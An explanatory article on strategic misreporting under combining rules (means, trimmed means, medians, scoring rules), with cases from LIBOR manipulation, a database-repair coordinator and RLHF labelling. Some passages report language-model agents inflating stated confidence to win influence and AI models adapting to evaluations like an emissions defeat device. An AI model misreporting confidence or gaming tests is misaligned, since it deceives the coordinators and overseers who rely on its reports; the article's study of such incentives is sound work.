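# Strategic misreporting when AI decisions rest on combined estimates

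## What goes wrong when an AI system decides from estimates that others report?

Strategic misreporting occurs when a person or a model submits an estimate that differs from what it believes, because the false figure leads to a decision or payment it prefers. Economists have long studied the problem in forecasting, voting and auctions. It now matters for AI systems too, because many of them make decisions by combining estimates from others, such as confidence scores from other models, forecasts from human experts and ratings from the people who label training data. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem among language models, where several agents contribute evidence, plans or candidate answers and a coordinator uses their stated confidence to decide which contributions get scarce attention, computing power or influence.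 An agent that wants more influence has a reason to overstate its confidence.

### A coordinator, five agents and a failed database

Suppose a company's database has stopped answering queries, and an AI coordinator must choose one of three repairs. It can switch to a standby copy, rebuild a damaged index, or roll back yesterday's configuration change. Five specialist agents, each a language model with its own tools and logs, report a probability of success for every repair. The coordinator averages the five reports on each repair and runs the repair with the highest average.

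Zhou and colleagues tested a similar set-up in which the agents diagnosed faults but did not repair them. Six specialist agents examined 50 incidents in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. They exchanged messages for two rounds, then competed for the two places in the coordinator's selection for further work.

The agents are the reporters, and the decision maker is the coordinator or the company behind it. An agent's belief is the probability it actually holds, and its report is the number it sends to the coordinator, which sees only reports. The coordinator's combining rule turns the reports on each repair into one number, here their mean. Its decision rule turns those numbers into an action, here running the repair with the highest mean. Afterwards the agents may receive a reward for accuracy. They may also have a stake, which is something they gain from one decision over another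 whether or not their forecasts were good. For example, an agent might get extra computing time if its favoured repair runs.

The coordinator wants a repair that works. It cannot observe that in advance, so it uses the mean report as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. For any one repair, write *p* for the true chance of success, *q̄* for the agents' average belief and *r̄* for their average report. The error in the proxy then splits into two parts:

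*r̄* − *p* = (*q̄* − *p*) + (*r̄* − *q̄*)

The difference *q̄* − *p* is honest error, which occurs when the agents are wrong about the database. When they report something other than what they believe, the difference *r̄* − *q̄* is strategic distortion. Better logs or better-trained agents reduce honest error but may leave the distortion unchanged. An experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026) isolated the distortion by giving a language-model agent its true probability of answering each task correctly. In one condition, the agent still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where that probability was low.

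### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, the idea that a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once decisions depend on it, is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that around 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than the relation implied. Goodhart thought this was partly because banks without those limits competed for deposits by offering higher interest. Similar equations failed in most developed countries, and the one that failed worst was almost always for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

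In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people now quote a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives conditions, based on how common very large errors are, under which choosing by a proxy becomes harmful rather than merely weak.

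Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the collapse. In the database case they look like this:

- Regressional: the repair with the highest mean probably owes part of its lead to overestimates, so on average it does worse than its number.
- Extremal: reports tracked success well on ordinary faults, where means ran from 0.4 to 0.8, but a repair with a mean of 0.99 may be of an odd kind for which the old relation fails.
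- Causal: the operator notices that confident reports accompany successful repairs and orders the agents to be more confident, which raises the reports and repairs nothing.
- Adversarial: an agent that gains when the rollback runs sends a higher figure for the rollback than it believes.

Companies have used the adversarial kind against regulators. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the same risk in testing AI models, which can adapt to the test without an engineer programming them to do so.

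Testing the coordinator on routine incidents may not expose the problem. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, the regressional form of Goodhart's law tends to appear first as optimisation increases, and the adversarial form last. Adversaries also have a reason to wait until the tests are over.

### Overestimates without any lying

A proxy can fail even when nobody games it. Braganza (2019) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that competition corrupts proxies through purely statistical mechanisms as well. The coordinator's choice among three repairs shows how large such an effect can be.

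Suppose each of the three repairs has a true success chance of 0.6, and the averaged estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the coordinator acts on the highest of the three. The highest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The highest estimate therefore averages about 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.685, while the chosen repair still works 60% of the time.

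Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the highest estimate leads to disappointment of this sort even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. The effect weakens when the options differ in value, because a clearly better option can have the highest estimate without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler kept that conclusion when they revised some of their simulated figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

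More options make the overestimate larger. With ten equally good repairs instead of three, the highest estimate would average about 0.754. Uneven noise can do more damage, because it changes which option gets chosen. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate will probably mean choosing one of the five that lose money.

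The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that propose changes to themselves, measure the results and keep what scores well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by *e*, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *e*. If the system keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements that pass are too high by about 1.53*e* on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half *e*.

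A decision maker can correct for honest errors by pulling each estimate towards the typical value. If true success chances vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors have the same spread, the best guess lies halfway between the estimate and 0.6, so an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.7. *Embedded Agency* recommends this Bayesian correction but cautions that the calculation is often infeasible, and that the result can be trusted only if the decision maker's starting assumptions about the world include the truth. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the coordinator expects less from the top-ranked repair but still chooses it.

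### What one inflated report adds

Now suppose one agent wants the rollback to run and adds 0.2 to its honest estimate for that repair, which raises the mean of the five reports by 0.04. All three repairs still have a true success chance of 0.6, and the averages still include the errors in the agents' honest estimates.

| Agents who add 0.2 for the rollback | Average winning estimate | Chance that the coordinator runs the rollback |
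|---|---|---|
| None | 0.685 | 33% |
| One | 0.700 | 45% |
| Two | 0.721 | 57% |

One agent's inflated report adds only 0.015 to the 0.085 overestimate that noise alone produces. It affects the choice much more, because it favours the rollback, whereas honest errors give all three repairs an equal chance. This does no damage while the repairs are equally good. But if the rollback really works only 50% of the time and the others 60%, the same inflation raises the rollback's chance of selection from about 11% to about 18%. Pulling all three means towards 0.6 by the same proportion does not help, because the rollback keeps any lead the inflated report gave it.

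### Why an agent would misreport

The most familiar motive for misreporting is a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the town park unless the forecast chance of rain exceeds a threshold, in which case the mayor will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, or collects a small kickback. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is just under the threshold, reporting a chance just over it moves the ceremony indoors. The forecaster gets the full benefit as soon as the report crosses the threshold, so a very small lie can be enough. An agent that receives extra computing time whenever the rollback runs has the same kind of incentive.

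An agent that wants only a good accuracy score, and does not care which decision the coordinator takes, can also have reason to mislead. Each figure the agents report is a conditional forecast of what would happen if the coordinator ran a particular repair. The operator can see whether a repair works only if it is run, and so can score only the forecasts about that repair. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the standby copy would work and nearly certain that rebuilding the index would fail. It can expect a better score if the coordinator runs the rebuild, and it can bring that about by understating the standby's chances. Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm with the first explicit, formal treatment of a decision maker who acts on such forecasts, and notes that they assumed experts with no direct interest in the decision.

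These motives call for different remedies. A decision maker who knows the size of an agent's stake can try to cancel it with a payment, but that payment will not reveal how an unused repair would have turned out. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related distinction within adversarial Goodhart, between agents who pursue their own aims and "cobra effects", in which an incentive set by the decision maker causes the problem. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them.

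### Proper scoring rules and strategyproofness

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecaster's report based on the eventual outcome. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The best-known example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) writes as (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. In that form, a lower score is better. Zhou and colleagues subtract it from 1, so an agent that reports *r* receives a score of 1 − (*r* − *y*)², and a higher score is better.

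Suppose an agent believes the rollback has a 0.6 chance of working. We also assume, for now, that the operator will learn the outcome whatever the coordinator does. If the agent reports 0.6, the expected squared gap is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so its expected score is 0.76. If it reports 0.8, the expected squared gap is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, so its expected score is 0.72. The exaggeration lowers the expected score by 0.04, which is (0.8 − 0.6)². In general, reporting *r* with a belief of *q* lowers the expected score by (*r* − *q*)², which is zero only when *r* = *q*.

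Some measures of accuracy that seem sensible reward misreporting. If the operator penalized the agent by the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, the agent with belief 0.6 would do best by reporting 1, because its expected penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for an honest report.

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is sure to be the best strategy only if the reporter cares about nothing but the score. If an agent must report 0.8 to get the rollback chosen, and values that outcome at more than 0.04 in the score's units, it gains by exaggerating.

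A rule is strategyproof if no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Whether a rule meets this standard depends on the whole arrangement, including what is at stake for the reporters. Zhou and colleagues similarly aim to make honesty an agent's unique best response, in expected reward, to every possible set of reports from the others. Under a weaker design, honesty might be the best response only when everyone else is honest, so an agent that expected another to misreport would have reason to misreport too.

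The coordinator's rule of running the repair with the highest mean estimate is not strategyproof. Suppose the standby has a mean of 0.60 and four of the five agents report an average of 0.58 for the rollback. The fifth agent wants the rollback, and its honest estimate is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 would give the rollback a mean of 0.584, and the coordinator would run the standby, but reporting 0.8 raises the mean to 0.624, so the coordinator runs the rollback. Choosing a repair at random would be strategyproof, but it would make no use of what the agents know about the database.

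## How far can one reporter move a mean, a trimmed mean or a median?

Every report affects a mean, however far it lies from the others. Two common alternatives, the median and the trimmed mean, limit the effect of extreme reports. The median is the middle report when all are put in order. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Both handle honest mistakes well, such as a misplaced decimal point, but they handle deliberate exaggeration less well than their reputation suggests.

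### One example under three rules

Suppose the coordinator has chosen a repair and must decide how long to keep the database offline. It asks five agents how many hours the repair will take, combines their answers and books a maintenance window of that length. The agents' true estimates are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 hours. If they report honestly, the mean is 4.8 hours and the median is 4. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports, is also 4.

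The agent whose true estimate is 10 aims for a ten-hour window. It can get exactly that under the mean by reporting 36, because the five reports then add up to 50. The same false report does not change the result under the trimmed mean or the median, because this agent's report was already the highest.

Now suppose that agent is honest, and the agent that believes 3 wants the longest window it can get. It reports 36 as well.

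| Reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 (all honest) | 4.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 36 (the agent that believes 10 exaggerates) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 36, 4, 5, 10 (the agent that believes 3 exaggerates) | 11.4 | 6.33 | 5 |

The trimmed mean discards the agent's report of 36 but still rises, because the report of 10 replaces the agent's honest 3 among the three reports averaged.

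Under a trimmed mean or a median, the other agents' reports limit how far one agent can move the result. If the other four reports, from lowest to highest, are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the trimmed mean stays between (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and (*b* + *c* + *d*)/3 whatever the fifth agent reports, and the median stays between *b* and *c*. For the agent that believes 3, the range is 2.67 hours under the trimmed mean and one hour under the median. One agent can move the mean any distance unless the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If the reports are probabilities, one agent in five can shift the mean by at most 0.2.

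A single reporter can barely move the median when the others agree, but can move it a long way when they split into two camps. If four reporters give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the fifth can put the median anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The same reporter can move the trimmed mean by at most 0.27 and the mean by at most 0.2.

### Moulin's theorem and its limit

If the decision maker asks reporters for their ideal results and takes the median, no reporter can gain by naming a different number. This holds when each reporter likes a result less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction, which economists call having single-peaked preferences. The mean and the trimmed mean lack this property.

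If a reporter wants the result to be 10 and honestly reports 10, but the median is 4, it can't gain by changing its report. Raising the report leaves the median at 4, and dropping it below 4 can only move the median further from 10. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a reporter whose ideal is below the median, and a reporter whose ideal is the median already has what it wants. This holds whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof.

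In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin showed how few rules share this property. He considered rules that use only the reporters' ideals, treat all reporters alike, and never produce a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. With *n* reporters, the strategyproof rules of this kind are exactly those that take the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 fixed numbers, called phantom votes. On a scale from 0 to 1 with five reporters, phantoms at 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the ordinary median, and four phantoms at 0 give the lowest report. No choice of phantoms gives the mean or the trimmed mean.

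The theorem protects reports of the result a person wants, but the coordinator asked how long each agent believes the repair will take. One agent believes the answer is 3 but wants the longest possible window, so its preferred result is at the top of the scale. When it reports 36, the median correctly counts this as a vote for a long window, but the coordinator gets a false estimate of the repair time.

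The two questions have the same answer only when a reporter wants the result to equal its own belief. Reporters may not want this even if they all want a good decision. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) cites Austen-Smith and Banks's finding that jurors who all want the correct verdict rarely do best by voting for what they believe. The same limit applies to a median of human ratings in model training, so a decision maker who wants raters to report their beliefs must give them a further incentive, such as payment for accuracy.

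### Trimming when everybody exaggerates

Figure skating has used trimmed means on the theory that a judge gains nothing from an extreme score that is discarded. Louis and colleagues asked what happens when all the reporters, not just one, report strategically. In their model, an odd number *n* of people have single-peaked preferences over results from 0 to 1, and the rule drops the *ω* highest and *ω* lowest reports.

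The usual test for a stable outcome, a Nash equilibrium, requires only that no single person can gain by changing their report. This barely narrows down the possible results here, because if all five people report the same number, such as 0.7, nobody can move the trimmed mean alone, so any number can be an equilibrium result. The researchers therefore used a stricter test, a strong equilibrium, in which no group of people can all gain by changing their reports together.

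Unless the rule trims everything except the median, in every strong equilibrium everyone whose ideal is below the result reports 0 and everyone whose ideal is above it reports 1. Only a person whose ideal equals the result may report a value in between.

Suppose the five ideals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Honest reports would give a mean of 0.39, a trimmed mean of 0.35 and a median of 0.25. The strategic reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 under both the mean and the trimmed mean. They give a mean of 0.4 and a trimmed mean of 0.33, which is the average of 0, 0 and 1. The median stays at 0.25.

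The strategic result always equals a median with phantom votes, as in Moulin's theorem. The *j*th phantom is at (*j* − *ω*)/(*n* − 2*ω*), or at 0 or 1 if that value is off the scale. Its position is the result the rule gives when *j* people report 1 and the rest report 0. More trimming moves the phantoms towards the ends of the scale, so the result moves towards the median person's ideal and away from the middle of the scale, but trimming doesn't give exaggerators a reason to stop exaggerating.

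The researchers tested this on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, with 45 students under each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different ideal number, which the whole group could see, and earned 100 points minus the distance between their ideal and the group's result. Students had a little over 20 seconds to vote, during which they could watch the others' votes and revise their own.

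| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a student's vote to that student's ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| From the group's result to the median student's ideal | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| From the group's result to the middle of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |

Dropping the highest and lowest votes made almost no difference to honesty. The gap between 20.3 and 19.5 was not statistically significant, and most votes under both rules were at an end of the scale. Under the median, votes were much closer to the students' ideals overall. The median student in each group voted an average of 2.8 points from their ideal, but the two students with the most extreme ideals missed theirs by 18.6, about as much as under the mean. Their votes rarely affected the result, so they had little reason to vote carefully. A decision maker who uses a median can therefore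 trust the middle report more than the others, but should be wary of reusing the individual reports for other purposes.

The experiment made strategic voting unusually easy because everyone knew everyone else's ideal and saw the votes as they came in. Reporters who know less about one another may exaggerate less effectively.

### LIBOR

The best-documented manipulation of a trimmed mean outside the laboratory is that of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR was a set of benchmark interest rates meant to reflect what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. By 2007, more than $300 trillion of financial contracts referred to it, according to Youle's *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (2014).

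Each working day in London, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow if it asked for offers, even if it had not borrowed anything. For each currency and length of loan, an agent dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the rates and averaged the rest.

*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes a common misconception that a single bank could not move this trimmed mean because trimming would remove its extreme quote. On 29 June 2012 the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel quoted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent for three-month loans. Removing the highest and lowest quotes gave a rate of 4.004. If the bank that quoted 3.90 had quoted 4.03 instead, the rate would have been 4.012, which is 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. The median would have risen slightly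 more that day, from 4.00 to 4.01.

Such small changes could be worth a lot of money. Eisl and colleagues cite a Deutsche Bank calculation that, on its positions of 30 September 2008, the bank could gain or lose €68 million from a one-basis-point move in LIBOR or its euro counterpart, Euribor.

#### Two motives for misreporting

Banks had trading positions that gained or lost with the rate. Regulators found that traders at Barclays had been asking the bank's rate submitters for favourable quotes since at least 2005. The UK's Financial Services Authority examined about 100 of these requests and found that the bank's quote was consistent with about 70% of them. The traders also understood trimming, and one wrote in November 2005, "WE HAVE TO GET KICKED OUT OF THE FIXINGS TOMORROW!!" A trimmed quote still changed which other quotes were averaged, just as the report of 36 hours did.

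Banks also wanted to look creditworthy. LIBOR's administrator published each quote under the bank's name, and a high quote suggested that other lenders saw the bank as risky. In November 2007, Barclays staff believed that 5.50% was the right figure for one of the dollar rates, but that it would put the bank 20 basis points above the others. They submitted 5.3%.

#### Evidence in the quotes

Youle looked for the trading motive in the quotes themselves. In the model, a bank gains from moving the rate but runs a greater risk of punishment the further its quote lies from its true borrowing cost. The US dollar panel had 16 banks for most of the period, and the rate was the average of the middle eight quotes. The bank's best quote *q* is then

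*q* = *c* + (*v*/8*δ*) × *G*(*q*)

where *c* is its true borrowing cost, *v* is what it gains per unit rise in the rate, *δ* measures how quickly the expected penalty grows, and *G*(*q*) is the chance that its quote falls in the middle eight. A bank that wants a lower rate has a negative *v* and shades its quote down. Once the quote drops out of the middle eight, a bigger lie adds risk without lowering the rate any further. Quotes should therefore bunch at the edge of the middle group.

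For each bank, Youle measured the distance between its quote and the fourth-lowest quote of the other fifteen, then compared these distances with those predicted from the banks' usual movements over time. Far more quotes than predicted were at or just above the fourth-lowest quote instead of just below it. The difference was significant at the 1% level in almost every period between January 2005 and January 2011. A bank that wanted only to look healthy would have had no particular reason to stop there, so the bunching suggests that trading positions mattered at many banks.

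Banks' wish to look creditworthy seems to have distorted the level of the rate more than their traders' requests did. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, estimated the effects of both motives from the three-month dollar quotes. In the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, published LIBOR was more than 20 basis points too low on average, mostly because banks were trying to appear safe. In the two years before September 2007, Bonaldi found almost no distortion, an average of 0.6 basis points, even though the Barclays traders were already making requests. Those requests may have had little average effect because the traders asked for high quotes on some days and low quotes on others, which would partly cancel out over time.

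Barclays agreed in 2012 to pay more than $400 million, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion that December. Bonaldi notes that by May 2015 banks had paid more than $9 billion in fines and settlements over the scandal.

#### How far one to three banks could move each rule

Eisl and colleagues took the actual quotes for three-month loans from January 2005 to June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest one, two or three quotes to match the highest and recalculated the rate. The table gives the average change in basis points.

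| Rule and number of banks | Australian dollar LIBOR (7–8 banks) | US dollar LIBOR (16–18 banks) | Euribor (at least 37 banks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, one bank | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean, one bank | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Median, one bank | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mean, three banks | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean, three banks | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Median, three banks | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

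A single bank could move the median less than the mean or the trimmed mean. In the dollar panel, its effect on the median was about 40% smaller than its effect on the trimmed mean. That smaller effect, 0.27 basis points, would still have been worth about €18 million to a bank with Deutsche Bank's exposure.

The ranking of the rules reversed when three banks colluded in the small Australian panel. If the three lowest of seven quotes move above the other four, the median becomes the highest of the original quotes. Choosing among these rules doesn't help much when colluders make up nearly half the panel. The researchers recommended larger panels as well as the median, though a larger LIBOR panel would have mixed banks with very different borrowing costs. They also tried picking at random one of the quotes left after trimming. The average effect was about the same as under the trimmed mean, but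 less predictable.

These figures measure only the effect of a false quote when every other bank's quote is held fixed. But in the Cyprus experiment, people adjusted to one another's exaggerations. No combining rule can remove a bank's wish to look creditworthy, because how creditworthy it looks depends on its own published quote, not on the average. Withholding the banks' names would weaken this motive, but Youle warns that it could make manipulation for trading profit harder to detect.

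### Replacing or checking the banks' word

Regulators concluded that benchmarks should be based on actual transactions. A false transaction costs more than a false statement, but a trader with a large enough position may still find it worthwhile. In *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman proposed a design that calculates the rate from transactions alone and uses the banks' reports to check those transactions.

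After the transactions, the administrator asks each bank for the rate at which it would lend to each of the others, then draws a threshold rate at random. If a bank's stated rate is below the threshold, the bank may have to make the loan. Understating the rate therefore risks an unprofitable loan, and overstating it risks missing a good one. The stated rates do not enter the benchmark, so a bank cannot move the benchmark by misstating them. The administrator uses them, sometimes together with the transactions, to calculate a comparison rate, and fines banks whose transactions look manipulated.

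The design separates the number that reporters can influence from the number that determines the outcome they care about. The administrator must be ready to arrange real loans, and the fines reduce manipulation without eliminating it, but the stated rates remain available when there are few transactions.

In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak studied how much weight a benchmark should give each transaction when traders may trade to move the benchmark. If the administrator cannot stop traders from splitting a large trade into small ones, the best unbiased linear rule weights each price by the volume traded. Giving small trades more weight per unit of volume would reward splitting.

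### When some experts are adversaries

So far each reporter has wanted a particular result. Some reports may instead be meant only to make the decision maker wrong, such as those from a model that an attacker has compromised. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) works out the best combining rule for that case.

In Guo and Kong's main model, *n* experts each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a repair will work. Of these, *k* are adversaries who know the true answer, see the honest experts' reports and coordinate their own. The decision maker knows *k*, but not who the adversaries are or how the honest experts' errors are related. It turns the answers into a probability, and its loss is the absolute gap between that probability and the truth (1 or 0). Regret is the difference between this loss and that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest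 reports and knows how they are related. Guo and Kong looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

If the adversaries' share is small enough, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops *k* reports from each end. When *x* of *n* experts say yes, it gives a probability of (*x* − *k*)/(*n* − 2*k*), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. With ten experts, two adversaries (*k* = 2) and seven yes answers, the result is 5/6, or about 0.83.

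Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each honest expert errs 20% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The result holds as long as adversaries make up no more than 37.5% of the experts. If *γ* is their share, the worst-case regret is 0.2 × (1 − *γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*). This is 0.27 when a fifth of the experts are adversaries and 0.5 when 37.5% are, which is no better than ignoring the experts and always answering one half. Adding experts does not improve the guarantee if the adversaries' share stays the same, because the guarantee must hold however the honest experts' errors are related.

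Guo and Kong also tested combining rules on 100 image classifiers, each right about 85% of the time, alongside adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. A simple majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time. Plain averaging did well with few adversaries but much worse as their number grew.

The guarantee depends on yes-or-no answers from equally well-informed experts. If experts report probabilities and one of them may know far more than the rest, a single adversary can defeat every combining rule. For example, one agent may have found the fault in its logs and report 1, while the other honest agents know nothing and report 0.5. The adversary reports 0. If the truth were the opposite, the informed agent would report 0 and the adversary 1, and the coordinator would see the same set of numbers. Its safest answer is therefore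 0.5, which wastes what the informed agent knows. A trimmed mean also gives 0.5, because it discards the informed agent's report along with the adversary's.

Guo and Kong's optimality result assumes that everyone except the adversaries is honest. In the model of Louis and colleagues, everyone has a stake, and nearly all of them exaggerate even with trimming. The LIBOR panel was closer to the second case, since many banks had positions that depended on the rate.

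A self-interested reporter is also easier to deal with than an adversary. An agent that gets extra computing time when the rollback runs will exaggerate in a predictable direction, and only if the gain exceeds any penalty. The operator can discount its reports on the rollback or change the reward, and can still rely on it for repairs in which it has no stake. An adversary may mislead about any repair, and a penalty for inaccuracy will not deter it if it values the coordinator's mistakes more than avoiding the penalty.

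## Can the people who rate a model's answers steer its training?

The agents and banks in the earlier examples reported on matters of fact, such as how long a repair would take or what a bank paid to borrow. People who rate a chatbot's answers report preferences, and no later event can show that someone who picked the shorter of two answers preferred the longer one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that such choices often express no real preference, which makes a false report even harder to define or detect.

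Developers use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Labellers do this for many prompts.
2. The developer fits a reward function, which gives every answer a number, so that the answers labellers picked tend to have higher numbers.
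3. The developer trains the model to write answers with high rewards.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If a labeller values answer *a* at *u*(*a*) and answer *b* at *u*(*b*), the model assumes they pick *a* with probability e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)). A gap of 1 between the two values means they pick the answer they value more 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Someone who always picks the friendlier answer therefore appears to care a great deal about friendliness. A labeller can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than their real values imply.

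### Three labellers and three answers

When a developer fits a single reward function to comparisons from many people, the fit has to combine conflicting preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward function flexible enough to give each answer any value.

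Borda count is known to reward misreporting. Suppose three labellers compare every pair of answers from A, B and C. An answer gets one point for each win and half a point each time a labeller has no preference.

| Labeller's true preferences | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A, then B, then C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second: B, then A and C equally | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Third: A and B equally, then C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
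| Total if all are honest | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Total if the first labeller picks C over B | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If everyone is honest, B has the highest reward and the developer trains the model to give B. The first labeller can get A instead by lying about one pair and saying that C is better than B. The lie doesn't hurt this labeller, because C is still far from winning. The developer sees only a stated preference for C over B, which could be sincere.

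### Exaggerating a feature that matters to nobody

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage such labellers can do. In their model, each answer has *d* measurable features, such as accuracy or length. Each of *k* labellers has a positive or negative weight for every feature, and their reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Labeller *i*'s reward for answer *a* to prompt *s* is written *θᵢ* · *φ*(*s*, *a*), where *θᵢ* lists the weights and *φ* lists the features. A labeller can make all their comparisons as though they had different weights. The developer wants the policy (the model's way of choosing answers) that maximises social welfare, which is the total of the labellers' true rewards.

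Some newer methods estimate each labeller's reward separately instead of pooling the comparisons, but labellers can manipulate these too. Suppose one answer scores ½ on each of two features, and another scores ¾ on the first feature and 0 on the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. A method that maximises total reward chooses the first answer, by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller claims a weight of −1 on the second feature, the weights on that feature cancel out, and the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off labeller, because a labeller can pretend that the fair compromise gives them no reward.

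A single labeller who lies can destroy almost all the welfare. The paper's example uses three features, which we can call accuracy, brand mentions, and emojis. Suppose no labeller may claim a weight above 1. Four labellers each put a weight of 0.25 on accuracy. The fifth works for the brand and puts a weight of 1 on brand mentions. Nobody cares about emojis.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Emojis | True total reward | Total if the fifth labeller claims to want only emojis |
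|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Full of emojis | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

The fifth labeller cannot succeed by asking for brand mentions, because the weight on brand mentions is already at the limit and the second answer contains so few. That answer contains plenty of emojis, so the fifth labeller can succeed by falsely claiming to want them. The fifth labeller gains 0.1, while the other four together lose 0.99. With fewer brand mentions, the remaining welfare would be closer to zero, and the fifth labeller would still benefit from the lie.

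This example depends on the honest labellers having weak preferences. If each of the four put a weight of 1 on accuracy, the plain answer would score 3.96 and the lie would fail.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A strategyproof RLHF method is one where labellers cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such method must, in the worst case, lose at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the achievable welfare, where *k* is the number of labellers. This worst-case loss is at least 80% with five labellers and 99% with a hundred.

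Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. The theorem covers rules that choose one winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance, when voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win. Any strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply to Moulin's median because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings.

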